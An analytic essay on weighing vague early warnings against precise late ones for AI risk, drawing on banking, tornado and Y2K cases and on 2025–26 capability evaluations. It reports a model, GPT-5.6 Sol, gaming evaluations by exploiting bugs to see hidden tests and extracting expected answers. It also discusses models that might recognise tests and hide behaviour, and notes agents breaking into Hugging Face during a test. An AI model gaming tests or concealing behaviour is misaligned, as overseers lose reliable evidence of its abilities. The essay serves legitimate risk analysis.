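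Economists who criticise the credit gap mostly object to its trend. A long boom pulls the trend up, so the gap can shrink while debt is still high. After a crash the trend can stay too high for years, so a new boom may go unnoticed. The estimated trend for a given quarter can also change once later data arrive, so a gap that looks like a clear warning in hindsight may have been smaller when the regulator had to decide.

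Indicators other than the credit gap also give long notice. Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann found in *Early warning indicators of banking crises* that household debt and cross-border debt have recently been about as informative as the total credit measures that the Bank for International Settlements already monitors. All of these indicators measure debt, so they are less reassuring than several indicators that fail for different reasons would be.

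### What carries over to AI

The lesson about thresholds applies to AI with little change. A company that sees weak signs of criminals misusing a model can respond as a train operator does to light shaking, with small, temporary steps such as checking more accounts by hand for a week. Withdrawing the model from paying customers is more like stopping a factory, and requires a stronger signal or a greater danger.

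Scoring AI warning signs separately at each horizon, as Drehmann and Juselius do with their indicators, would also be useful. Anyone who proposes a warning sign for dangerous AI could report how well it would have predicted earlier developments one, two and three years ahead, and whether the proposed response fits within that time. Researchers can do this for forecasts of benchmark scores or of when models will manage a particular task, because those events are frequent, but not for forecasts of disasters.

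AI differs most from the other fields in how little past data forecasters have. Regnier and Harr had 53 years of storm tracks, and the hurricane centre can compare its forecasts with new storms every season. Seismologists have too few recordings of strong shaking to measure error rates directly, so Minson and colleagues simulated their earthquakes. But seismologists know how the number of earthquakes falls with magnitude, so they can use the many small ones to estimate how often large ones happen. Banking economists have 25 crises and no comparable rule. AI disasters have neither a record nor an established rule that links small accidents to large ones, so using the 76% from hurricanes as an estimate for AI would be a mistake.

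Banks and AI companies also differ from storms in that they react to forecasts. Most of the 25 crises happened before regulators used the credit gap to set capital requirements. If a high gap now means stricter rules, lenders have a reason to move loans to places where the gap does not count them, and it may become less accurate. Similarly, a developer who knows which test score would delay a release can choose tests, or train the model, to stay below that score.

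A successful response can also make a good warning look false. After an evacuation, everyone can see whether the hurricane hit. If regulators raise capital requirements and no crisis follows, nobody can be sure whether the alarm was false or the capital prevented the crisis. In the worked example, the early alarm sounds in 340 of 1,000 cases, and the threat is real in 70 of those. Suppose responding stopped 90% of the real threats completely, instead of averting 90% of the loss from each. Observers would see harm after only 7 of the 340 alarms, and the false-alarm share would look like 98% rather than 79%.

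Banking economists can partly correct for this by comparing countries that raised capital requirements with countries that did not. Comparing companies might do the same for some AI safeguards, such as limits on who can use a model. It would not work for a danger that any one company could create for everybody, because no group would be unaffected.

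## What does a false alarm cost beyond the wasted response?

In the worked example, a false alarm costs only the 12 spent on the response. But people may also trust the next alarm less and ignore it even if it is true. The response may also do lasting harm. For example, a licensing law passed against a threat that didn't exist could keep small AI developers out of the market for years. If that harm costs 0.7 a year for ten years after the alarm has proved false, it adds 7 to the original 12.

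### A penalty for each false alarm

Let F be the extra loss from each false alarm, including reduced trust and lasting harm. This loss lowers the net value of acting on an alarm by (1 − p) × f × F.

The early signal gives a false alarm in 27% of cases and the late signal in 1.8%. If each false alarm costs F beyond the wasted response, the early signal is worth 2.22 − 0.27F and the late signal 0.54 − 0.018F. The early signal is worth more until F reaches about 6.7, a little over half the cost of a full response. Above about 8.2, the early alarm isn't worth acting on, while the late alarm is worth acting on until F reaches about 30.

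| Penalty F | Respond fully on the early alarm | Respond on the late alarm | Hedge on the early alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.22 | 0.54 | 3.17 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 0.49 | 3.12 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 3.07 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.36 | 2.99 |

The last column uses the hedge from earlier, which costs 4 and raises the effectiveness of a late response to 80%. It assumes that only a false full response carries the penalty, because few outsiders notice a company rehearsing an emergency plan. If every false hedge damaged trust as much as a false full response, hedging would still be better than relying on the late signal until F reached about 10.

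The penalty also raises the standard of evidence for acting. An early alarm needs a likelihood ratio of at least 1.4 to justify a full response if F is zero, and at least 2.2 if F is 6.7. The early signal's ratio is 2.3, so it barely passes the higher threshold.

The value of the early signal gives a rough idea of how large F might be. If a false alarm made everyone ignore the signal at the next similar decision, the loss would be 2.22. Lost trust alone would make F as large as 6.7 only if one false alarm made everyone ignore the signal for the next three decisions. Whether people stop listening that completely is an empirical question, which researchers have studied mostly with weather warnings.

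### Do people stop listening?

The cry wolf effect is the idea that false alarms make people ignore later warnings. US tornado warnings are a good place to look for it, because about three in four are false.

The economists Simmons and Sutter found that US tornadoes from 1986 onwards killed and injured more people in places where a larger share of warnings had been false (*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, 2009). Their regression model allowed for the strength of the tornado and the length of the warning. Simmons later told the Christian Science Monitor, in *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, that reducing false alarms had merit, although forecasters had done so by raising their threshold for warning rather than by becoming more skilful.

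In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people what they did when the warning came, which casualty records don't show. They interviewed 804 people by telephone after 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010, usually within a month. For each extra percentage point in a county's false-alarm share, the odds that a resident had taken any protective action were about 2% lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 5% lower.

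But few of these people seemed to know that false alarms were common. About 65% rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a scale of 1 to 10, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. These ratings did not predict what people did, while their county's official false-alarm share did. People might learn from experience without keeping count. The storms themselves may also have produced part of the result. The official figure covered three years, including the year of the storm, so a visible tornado could both lower a county's false-alarm share and send its residents to shelter. Trainor and colleagues urge caution, and only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part.

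For *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 adults in 12 southeastern US states online in 2016 about tornado warnings. On average, 87% of the warnings in respondents' counties had been false, but respondents put the share at 39%. The actual share predicted neither their estimates nor whether they had taken action. People who perceived more false alarms were slightly more likely to have acted, with odds about 0.8% higher for each percentage point. One possible explanation is that people who take shelter are more likely to remember the times when nothing happened.

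The disagreement may come partly from the places studied. About 30% of Lim and colleagues' respondents lived in counties where every recent warning had been false, which leaves less variation to detect an effect. The survey also took place after phones began carrying emergency alerts. People also find it harder to remember what they did in an older storm than in one last month. Researchers could not assign false alarms at random in either survey, so neither survey can settle the question.

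In the 2016 survey, about 44% of respondents agreed that a false alarm would make them more critical of later warnings, but 58% agreed that it would make them more likely to listen and follow directions. Their strongest feelings after a false alarm were relief and gratitude. These answers are about imagined future behaviour, and people may act less sensibly in practice.

A true warning can also look false if it comes too early. Black and Ashley (2011) cite earlier work by Simmons and Sutter in which tornado casualties fell as warning time increased to about 15 minutes. With longer warnings, deaths were higher than with no warning, possibly because people decided the alarm was false when no tornado appeared. If this explanation is right, someone who warns about AI years ahead should say when the harm is likely, so that people don't dismiss the warning after a year without harm.

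### Probabilities and reasons

Laboratory experiments can vary the rate of false alarms while keeping everything else the same. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, asked students to decide on each of 60 simulated nights whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night cost $5,000. A computer advised salting when the chance of frost was above 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. The share of its advice to salt that proved unnecessary ranged from 68% at the 10% threshold to 53% at the 40% threshold. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) also describes the task.

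Among the 354 students analyzed, trust rose modestly as false alarms became rarer, from 2.3 to 2.8 on a six-point scale. But students followed the advice most closely at the two middle thresholds. Advising salt only above 40% cut false alarms but made the advice worse, since the best policy was to salt above 20%. Students followed that advice no more often than they would have by chance.

Adding the probability of frost helped more than cutting false alarms. Among students who saw only the advice, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% did not significantly change trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. Showing the probability alongside advice based on the 20% threshold significantly increased compliance and reduced the average expected cost per night from $1,050 to $991. The best possible figure was $920.

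Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, found a similar pattern in a game that closely resembles the cost-loss rule. In each of 100 rounds, students chose between paying a fixed cost and risking a loss of 100 tokens. Some saw the probability of the loss, some saw a recommendation, and some saw both. When the forecast meant students should depart from their usual choice, those who saw the probability did so 88% of the time when the cost was high and 94% when it was low. Those who saw only a recommendation did so 62% and 68% of the time. Recommendations worked better when the right choice was to carry on as usual.

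False alarms also did more damage among students who saw only a recommendation. Bolton and Katok's estimates imply that each earlier wrong forecast cut these students' odds of heeding a call for change by about 9%, compared with about 5% for the others. A recommendation sounds certain, so a wrong one may look like a mistake, whereas a forecast of 80% allows for being wrong one time in five.

In a second study, Bolton and Katok told some students how the recommendation weighed the cost against the expected loss, but this produced little of the benefit of showing the probability. Explaining the reasoning might matter more outside the laboratory, where people suspect motives. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that did not happen, 35% described a warning with no good basis, and a few accused forecasters of lying.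 The National Weather Service has no routine way to tell the public that a warning was false or why.

We can put the laboratory estimate into the worked example. If people heed an alarm 62% of the time and a false alarm cuts the odds by 9%, they will heed the next one about 60% of the time, which lowers the early signal's value by about 0.05 per decision. It would take more than 130 later decisions for F to reach 6.7. The cry wolf effect is therefore far too small to remove the early signal's advantage if trust in AI warnings behaves like trust in this game. But students playing for a few dollars have no reputation to protect. A minister who shut down a popular product over a false alarm might refuse to act on any AI warning for years, including warnings about unrelated dangers.

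Trust may also be more fragile when the danger is rare. Sawada and colleagues (2022) built a mathematical model of a community in which floods, memories of floods and trust in warnings affect one another. Changes in trust mattered more where floods were infrequent. Better forecasting made the value of the warning system more sensitive to trust, so improving the forecasts does not remove the problem. These results come from a simplified simulation, not from observed communities, but the finding about rare events fits AI disasters well, since a system that has never correctly predicted a disaster has little to rebuild its reputation on.

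### When a successful warning looks false

A successful response can make a correct warning look false, which is often called the prevention paradox. This adds to the credibility penalty, and more effective responses bring the forecaster more undeserved blame. In the previous section's example, where a response stops 90% of real threats completely, the early alarm looks false in 333 of every 1,000 cases instead of 270. If each of those 333 cases carries the penalty F, and a late response stops 20% of real threats, the early signal loses its advantage when F exceeds about 5.7 instead of 6.7.

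The year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, is the standard disputed example of a false alarm. Programmers had stored years as two digits, so software might read 2000 as 1900 and fail. By common estimates, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Only scattered faults occurred on 1 January 2000.

One explanation for how few problems the Y2K bug caused is that the repairs worked. Sceptics reply that countries that had spent much less, such as Italy and South Korea, also had few problems. Defenders of the spending answer that those countries depended less on old software and benefited when suppliers elsewhere repaired products they also used. Comparing countries can't settle the matter, because repairs made in one country also helped others. The fault may have been real and much of the spending still unnecessary.

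### GPT-2's staged release

The release of GPT-2 is an easier case to judge, because the precaution ended. In February 2019, OpenAI announced this language model, which could write fluent paragraphs on almost any subject. The company published only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

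The case for calling this a false alarm is fairly strong if the alarm was about GPT-2 itself. In August 2019, two computer science graduates published their own copy of the full model, and from November anybody could use the original. The precaution was no longer in place, so the prevention paradox can't explain why no serious harm followed. Critics at the time accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and complained that other researchers could not check its results.

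The case for the warning is that OpenAI described a risk and did not predict a disaster. The delay did little harm, and it gave outside researchers time to study how convincing the text was and how well software could detect it. The broader concern also proved right, since later models made spam and fake articles cheap to produce. The two readings differ over whether the alarm was about harm from GPT-2 itself or from the line of models it began. A company that issues a similar warning could avoid some of this argument by saying which it means and what would show that the warning was wrong.

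It is also reasonable to treat the staged release as a hedge. Delaying a research model by nine months was a small sacrifice, and one harmless outcome is almost no evidence about whether the hedge was worth taking.

The loss of trust is harder to judge. People still bring up GPT-2 when they dismiss later warnings from AI companies, but they might have been sceptical anyway. No study seems to have followed the same people from one AI warning to the next and measured whether a false alarm made them less likely to act on the second. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that false positives erode credibility and create pressure to relax safety standards, which is plausible, but the paper does not measure either effect.

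Mengesha also argues that the risk of setting a threshold wrongly makes companies prefer to leave their plans open to interpretation. If a company never states what would trigger a response, nobody can show that it raised a false alarm, but nobody else can plan around its warnings. Bolton and Katok's results suggest that publishing a probability with each warning would reduce the penalty for being wrong, though nobody has tested this with warnings from companies that profit when people think their products are powerful.

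## How late does precise evidence of dangerous AI capabilities arrive?

The late signal in the worked example has a false-alarm rate of 2%. If that rate rose above about 7%, the signal would be worth nothing on its own, because a late response averts too little of the loss to justify many false alarms. The case for waiting therefore depends on late evidence about AI being very precise. Since 2025, AI companies and outside testers have published enough decisions with dates to check how precise this evidence has been and how much time it left to respond.

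The dates show when a company reached a conclusion about a model and when it released the model. Nobody knows when serious harm would have followed, so the time until release is only a rough substitute for lead time.

### Hacking: from High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, and calls for stronger safeguards at Critical. In hacking, a High model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. A Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal.

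The first warning was a forecast in November 2025, when OpenAI judged that its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below the High threshold but expected models to cross it "in the near future". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*, the scores of OpenAI's models on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system to find hidden text, had risen from 27% to 76% in three months. OpenAI also placed its next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High.

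On 5 February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having High hacking capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the model did. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model was the first to pass all three of the company's hacking tests, but the tests are easier than real attacks, so passing them is necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency, which OpenAI measures by having models attack real web applications. On that test, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%, a difference of about three attempts in 102 if both faced the same 34 challenges three times each. The two models also scored the same on capture-the-flag challenges, so their results differed little on two of the three tests, although OpenAI treated only GPT-5.3-Codex as High.

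Six months later, OpenAI was testing Astra, which it had not yet released. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating, a conclusion it had reached the night before, after a few days of tests. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described "preliminary evidence" that Astra might be Critical. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated it Critical, the first of the company's models to receive that rating. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later.

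| Date | OpenAI's position on hacking | Time before Astra's release began |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Models will reach High in the near future | 9–10 months |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex may be High | 210 days |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra may be Critical | 27 days |
| 18 August 2026 | Preliminary evidence that Astra may be Critical | 16 days |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra is Critical | 2 days |

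The September evidence was much more precise than February's. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of writing attacks for known flaws. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra far outperformed the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that took over the host computer when a well-protected browser opened a file. But the definition of Critical refers to many hardened systems, and the expert tests OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system, so the company still had to judge whether the results would generalise.

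On 7 August, before it had the more precise evidence, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and extended its monitoring to everything the model did as an agent. The next 25 days of testing mostly confirmed a response already under way. Outsiders had 27 days' notice that Astra might be Critical but only two days' notice that it was. The initial release limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, so most would-be attackers faced a longer delay.

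A model can also do damage before its release. Earlier that summer, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, and the break-in happened before OpenAI had rated any model Critical, so the rating came too late to warn of that kind of harm.

### Government tests of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts.

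One success is enough to show that a model can do something, so the result is precise on that question. It is much less precise about reliability, since 3 successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. It also leaves open what would happen outside the test, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had gained access, but could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

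The results also went out of date quickly. Mythos Preview initially failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. By May, a newer version of the same model had finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and the first simulation in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Testing one version therefore gives only limited evidence about the version that people will eventually use.

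People also disagreed about what the evidence meant. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview dangerous enough to launch an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, sceptics argue that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed its launch. That is some evidence against the most alarming reading, but there might also have been no catastrophe because GPT-5.5's safeguards worked or because attackers had not yet learned to use it.

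AISI's forecasts changed even faster than its test results. The institute estimates the length of hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. The revision cut the expected time for a tenfold increase from about 27 months to about 16, so a planner who relied on the November figure would have lost about 11 months of expected lead time. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI did not know whether they marked a new trend or a one-off jump.

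The test suite causes part of that uncertainty. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI limits how much computation each model can use, because without the limit success rates are too high to calculate a task length. The limit makes it possible to compare models, but the results understate what the models can do.

### Biology: decisions in 2025 and a trial in 2026

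Companies had to decide about biological risks well before anybody had tested the danger directly. Anthropic's rules require stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for a model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also require ASL-3 if the company hasn't yet established that a model is far enough below that threshold.

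Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the threshold for ASL-3 protections, but it had improved on some relevant tests, so Anthropic decided to prepare the protections for its next leading model, Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Opus 4 then did clearly better than its predecessor, and the company could not rule out that it needed the protections. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told TIME that the company's modelling suggested somebody might be able to use such a model to try to make a virus like the one that causes COVID, though *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that the company was not certain. Anthropic kept the option of removing the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

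OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks. It treated the model as High in biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), earlier models were already close to the threshold, and several seemingly minor improvements could together take a model across it. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted by Fortune (2025), said that releasing the model without the safeguards for that level would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI treated GPT-5 the same way soon afterwards.

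The tests behind the ChatGPT agent decision gave mixed results. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the model ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. It answered four, compared with an average of 1.5 for the earlier model o3. But it failed the hard virology questions that o3 also failed. Seven experts who spent three to five hours with it thought it could greatly help graduate students with laboratory experience. They also found mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

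Both companies used a very sensitive trigger for safeguards, which applies whenever they can't rule out the danger. The cost-loss rule supports that choice if the safeguards are cheap. Anthropic expected its filters to add only moderate computing costs and to block a narrow range of legitimate requests by mistake. Being unable to rule out the danger would be a much weaker reason for a response as expensive as cancelling the model.

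A more rigorous test was already running. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading AI models alongside the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over 39 four-hour sessions, the participants attempted tasks that resemble recreating a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without it.

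The trial was too small to show much about the size of the effect, so its result is less reassuring than it looks. The ratio of the two success rates could plausibly lie between 0.24 and 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. That is a hit rate of 0.36, about half that of the early signal in the worked example. If we assume a false-alarm rate of 5%, the usual limit in such trials, someone who thought a doubling was 50% likely should still think it about 40% likely after a negative result.

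The trial's details are also inconclusive. People with AI got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked and did somewhat better at growing cells. But the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. AISI found a larger effect on a narrower task. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus if they had AI as well as the internet. Both results could be true if AI helps far more with planning an experiment than with carrying it out.

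The trial was also slow compared with the pace of model releases. The laboratory work ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and participants had GPT-5 for only the last 15 days and Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last four. The paper appeared on 18 February 2026, 180 days after the work finished. That was seven months after OpenAI's decision about ChatGPT agent and about nine months after Anthropic's decision about Opus 4. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex by then. Hong and colleagues warn that newer models and more skilled users could change the result, and that nobody should use it to estimate the worst case.

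### One measurement with three answers

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete on its own. Its main figure is the 50% time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated 162 minutes, with a plausible range from 75 to 350 minutes. The figure was in line with the existing trend, and METR judged the model a low-risk improvement.

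The same method failed on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 because the result depended on how METR scored the attempts in which Sol cheated. METR (2026) found that Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In some tasks Sol exploited bugs to learn about hidden tests, and in one it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | Plausible range |
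|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tests can measure |

The range in the middle row runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work. Testers can normally reduce uncertainty by running a test more times, but more runs wouldn't settle whether an answer obtained by cheating shows ability. A model that gets around the rules has not done the task, but getting around them may take considerable skill, and someone worried about a model escaping control would want to know about it.

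METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Most early warnings come from extrapolating a trend, and here extrapolation helped METR assess a model that already existed. OpenAI had the right to review the post, although METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions.

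A lack of warning from late tests may also become harder to interpret. Sol's cheating was fairly easy to spot, and METR took that as a sign that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If a future model showed far fewer such problems, METR might worry more, because the model might have learned to hide them. A model that recognises tests and conceals its behaviour could push the late signal's hit rate below the 77% that hedging requires in the worked example, without anyone noticing.

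### Vague early or vague late?

In six of these judgements, the first late tests could not settle the model's status. The models were Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 in biology, GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra in hacking, and GPT-5.6 Sol in autonomous research. Astra was the only one whose developer announced a firm finding of danger before release, and OpenAI, its developer, had already begun responding by then. In the other five cases, the choice was closer to one between vague early and vague late evidence.

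The six cases attracted attention because they were hard, so they are not a fair sample of all tests. Late tests often give a clear result when a model is well below a threshold. They did so for Claude Sonnet 3.7 in biology, and for ChatGPT agent in hacking, where the model could not complete OpenAI's simulated attack on an online shop without being given part of the solution. Anthropic observed that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold. Late evidence therefore tends to be least precise for the models where precision matters most. Tests also run out of difficult tasks as models improve, as AISI's and METR's did, and writing harder ones takes time.

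The early warnings also came only shortly before the decisions they anticipated. OpenAI first treated a model as High in hacking two to three months after saying it expected models to reach that level soon. In June 2025 it described its preparations for High capability in biology, only weeks before the ChatGPT agent decision. Both forecasts appear to have been right, but this is weak evidence of skill, because OpenAI both made the forecasts and decided whether they had come true, under a rule that required only that it could not rule out the danger.

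Someone could accept all of this and still have good reasons to trust late tests far more than forecasts. No forecast could have shown that Astra would break out of a particular browser. Before the novice trial, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the people with AI (about 21 people) and 12% of those without it (about 9) would complete the core tasks. Only four people with AI and five without it did. Although the trial was too small to measure the effect of AI, it showed that the forecasters had greatly underestimated how hard the work was. A decision maker who waits also keeps the earlier forecasts, so the evidence can't get worse.

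But better evidence is not always worth acting on by the time it arrives. If the late signal in the worked example had a false-alarm rate of 10% instead of 2%, its likelihood ratio would be 9.5, still about four times that of the early signal. Yet acting on it would be worthwhile only if the response cost less than about 10, instead of 12.

A vaguer late signal harms someone who has already hedged much less. In the worked example, raising the late signal's false-alarm rate to 10% reduces the value of hedging on the early alarm from 3.17 to 2.84, which is still more than the 2.22 from responding fully to the early alarm.

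## Which AI safeguards have to be started before the evidence is clear?

A safeguard has to be started before the evidence is clear if waiting would leave too little time for it to take effect. Outsiders had 27 days' notice that OpenAI's Astra might be Critical in hacking and two days' notice that it was. That is enough time to restrict access to a model, but not to build a secure data centre or stockpile masks.

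The table compares six measures, roughly from fastest to slowest. Entries marked "est." are rough judgements that no study has tested.

| Measure | Time before it works | Cost | Reversible? | Warning it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting access to a model | Hours to days (est.) | Lost sales and lost benefits to honest users | Yes, unless the developer has published the weights | Late |
| Pausing a training run | Hours to days (est.) | Idle staff and chips, and ground lost to rivals | Yes, but the lost time is gone | Late |
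| Patching software | Weeks at well-staffed companies, months or years elsewhere (est.) | Engineers' time | Rarely needs reversing | Late, if defenders get the model first |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | One to three years (est.) | Small per order, spread over many suppliers (est.) | Yes, by repealing the rule | Early |
| Stockpiling protective equipment | One to three years (est.) | High at first, then storage and replacement (est.) | Partly, since other outbreaks need the same equipment | Early |
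| Protecting model weights against states | Two to three years or more | Tens of billions of dollars for full-scale sites | The building cost is sunk, but operators can relax the rules | Early |

The fast measures are easy to reverse, so a company can use them on fairly weak evidence and stop if a better test finds nothing. Open models are the exception because their weights are already public. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) adds that nobody can properly evaluate an open model at the last minute unless standards and tests already exist. Those tests have to assume that attackers will remove the model's built-in safeguards. A late test is therefore useful for an open model only if somebody built it early and runs it before release.

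### Mythos and the defenders' head start

Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that AISI tested in April 2026, is an example of what defenders can do with a late warning. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. On 7 April the company announced that it would not release the model generally. Instead, it would share the model with more than 40 organisations so that they could find and fix flaws first, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026). The first partners in this effort, Project Glasswing, included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation.

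Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a few weeks of lead time might have been all the defenders needed. Companies such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks used their private access to find and patch flaws before attackers could exploit them. If Leicht and Phillips-Robins are right, a late warning was enough.

Anthropic's own figures suggest that patching went more slowly. *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 22 May, 45 days after the launch, reported that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Progress now depended on how fast people could confirm flaws, report them to the software's owners and fix them, rather than on how fast they could find them.

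The security expert Bruce Schneier was blunter in June, writing in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem. He also denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. If he is right about that, some attackers may already have had comparable tools, and the defenders had less of a head start than it seemed.

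A patch protects nobody until someone installs it, so the response time includes every step through installation. Mythos shortened the first step. A late warning may still be enough for a company that owns its code, has engineers to spare and can send updates straight to its users. It is unlikely to be enough for a hospital whose old equipment no longer gets updates from its maker. In the worked example, waiting is better than acting on the early alarm only if a late response averts more than about 46% of the loss. Fixing the most dangerous flaws first might achieve that, but Anthropic has not published enough detail to check this.

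The obvious improvement is to speed up the later steps. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic promises to gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patches installed.

A government can also set up a channel for warnings before it knows which model will prompt one. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* proposes an office that would receive reports of dangerous capabilities from developers and pass them to whichever agency can respond. In its example, a developer finds that its model can exploit software flaws without help, and the US cybersecurity agency arranges for infrastructure operators to use the model to find and patch flaws in their own systems. The Federation estimated that the office would initially need $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports.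 The responding agencies would need more money, but the office alone is cheap enough to set up before any warning arrives.

### Masks, vaccines and DNA orders

Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that biological defences can't follow the Mythos pattern. Developing vaccines, making buildings and services more resilient and stockpiling equipment all take a long time, and the United States could not build those defences after developing the models that make attacks easier. They recommend screening DNA orders, watching for new pathogens and buying protective equipment ahead of time. They give no durations, so the figures in the table are guesses about how long it takes to pass a rule or fill a warehouse. The guesses would have to be many times too long for either measure to fit into 27 days.

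Stockpiles reduce the harm after an attack, while screening makes the attack harder, whichever AI model gave the advice. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, raised the possibility in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment that restrictions on materials and technologies such as DNA synthesis could make these weapons infeasible even for someone with expert help. Screening would also hinder attackers who used no AI, and stockpiled masks are useful in an ordinary pandemic. These other uses lower the net cost of both measures, as they did for the Red Cross's durable supplies.

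Waiting has also not produced clear evidence about biological risk. Karnofsky (2026) reports in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that more than nine months after Anthropic adopted stricter protections for Claude Opus 4, and despite a well-resourced randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A government that had waited for such evidence before ordering masks would still not have ordered them by then.

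### Protecting weights against states

A government that stole a model's weights could run the model without its developer's safeguards. RAND researchers rank defences against such theft on a scale up to Security Level 5, which should withstand the most capable states. According to Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, the United States would still be years away from providing that level of protection even if its security depended on it tomorrow.

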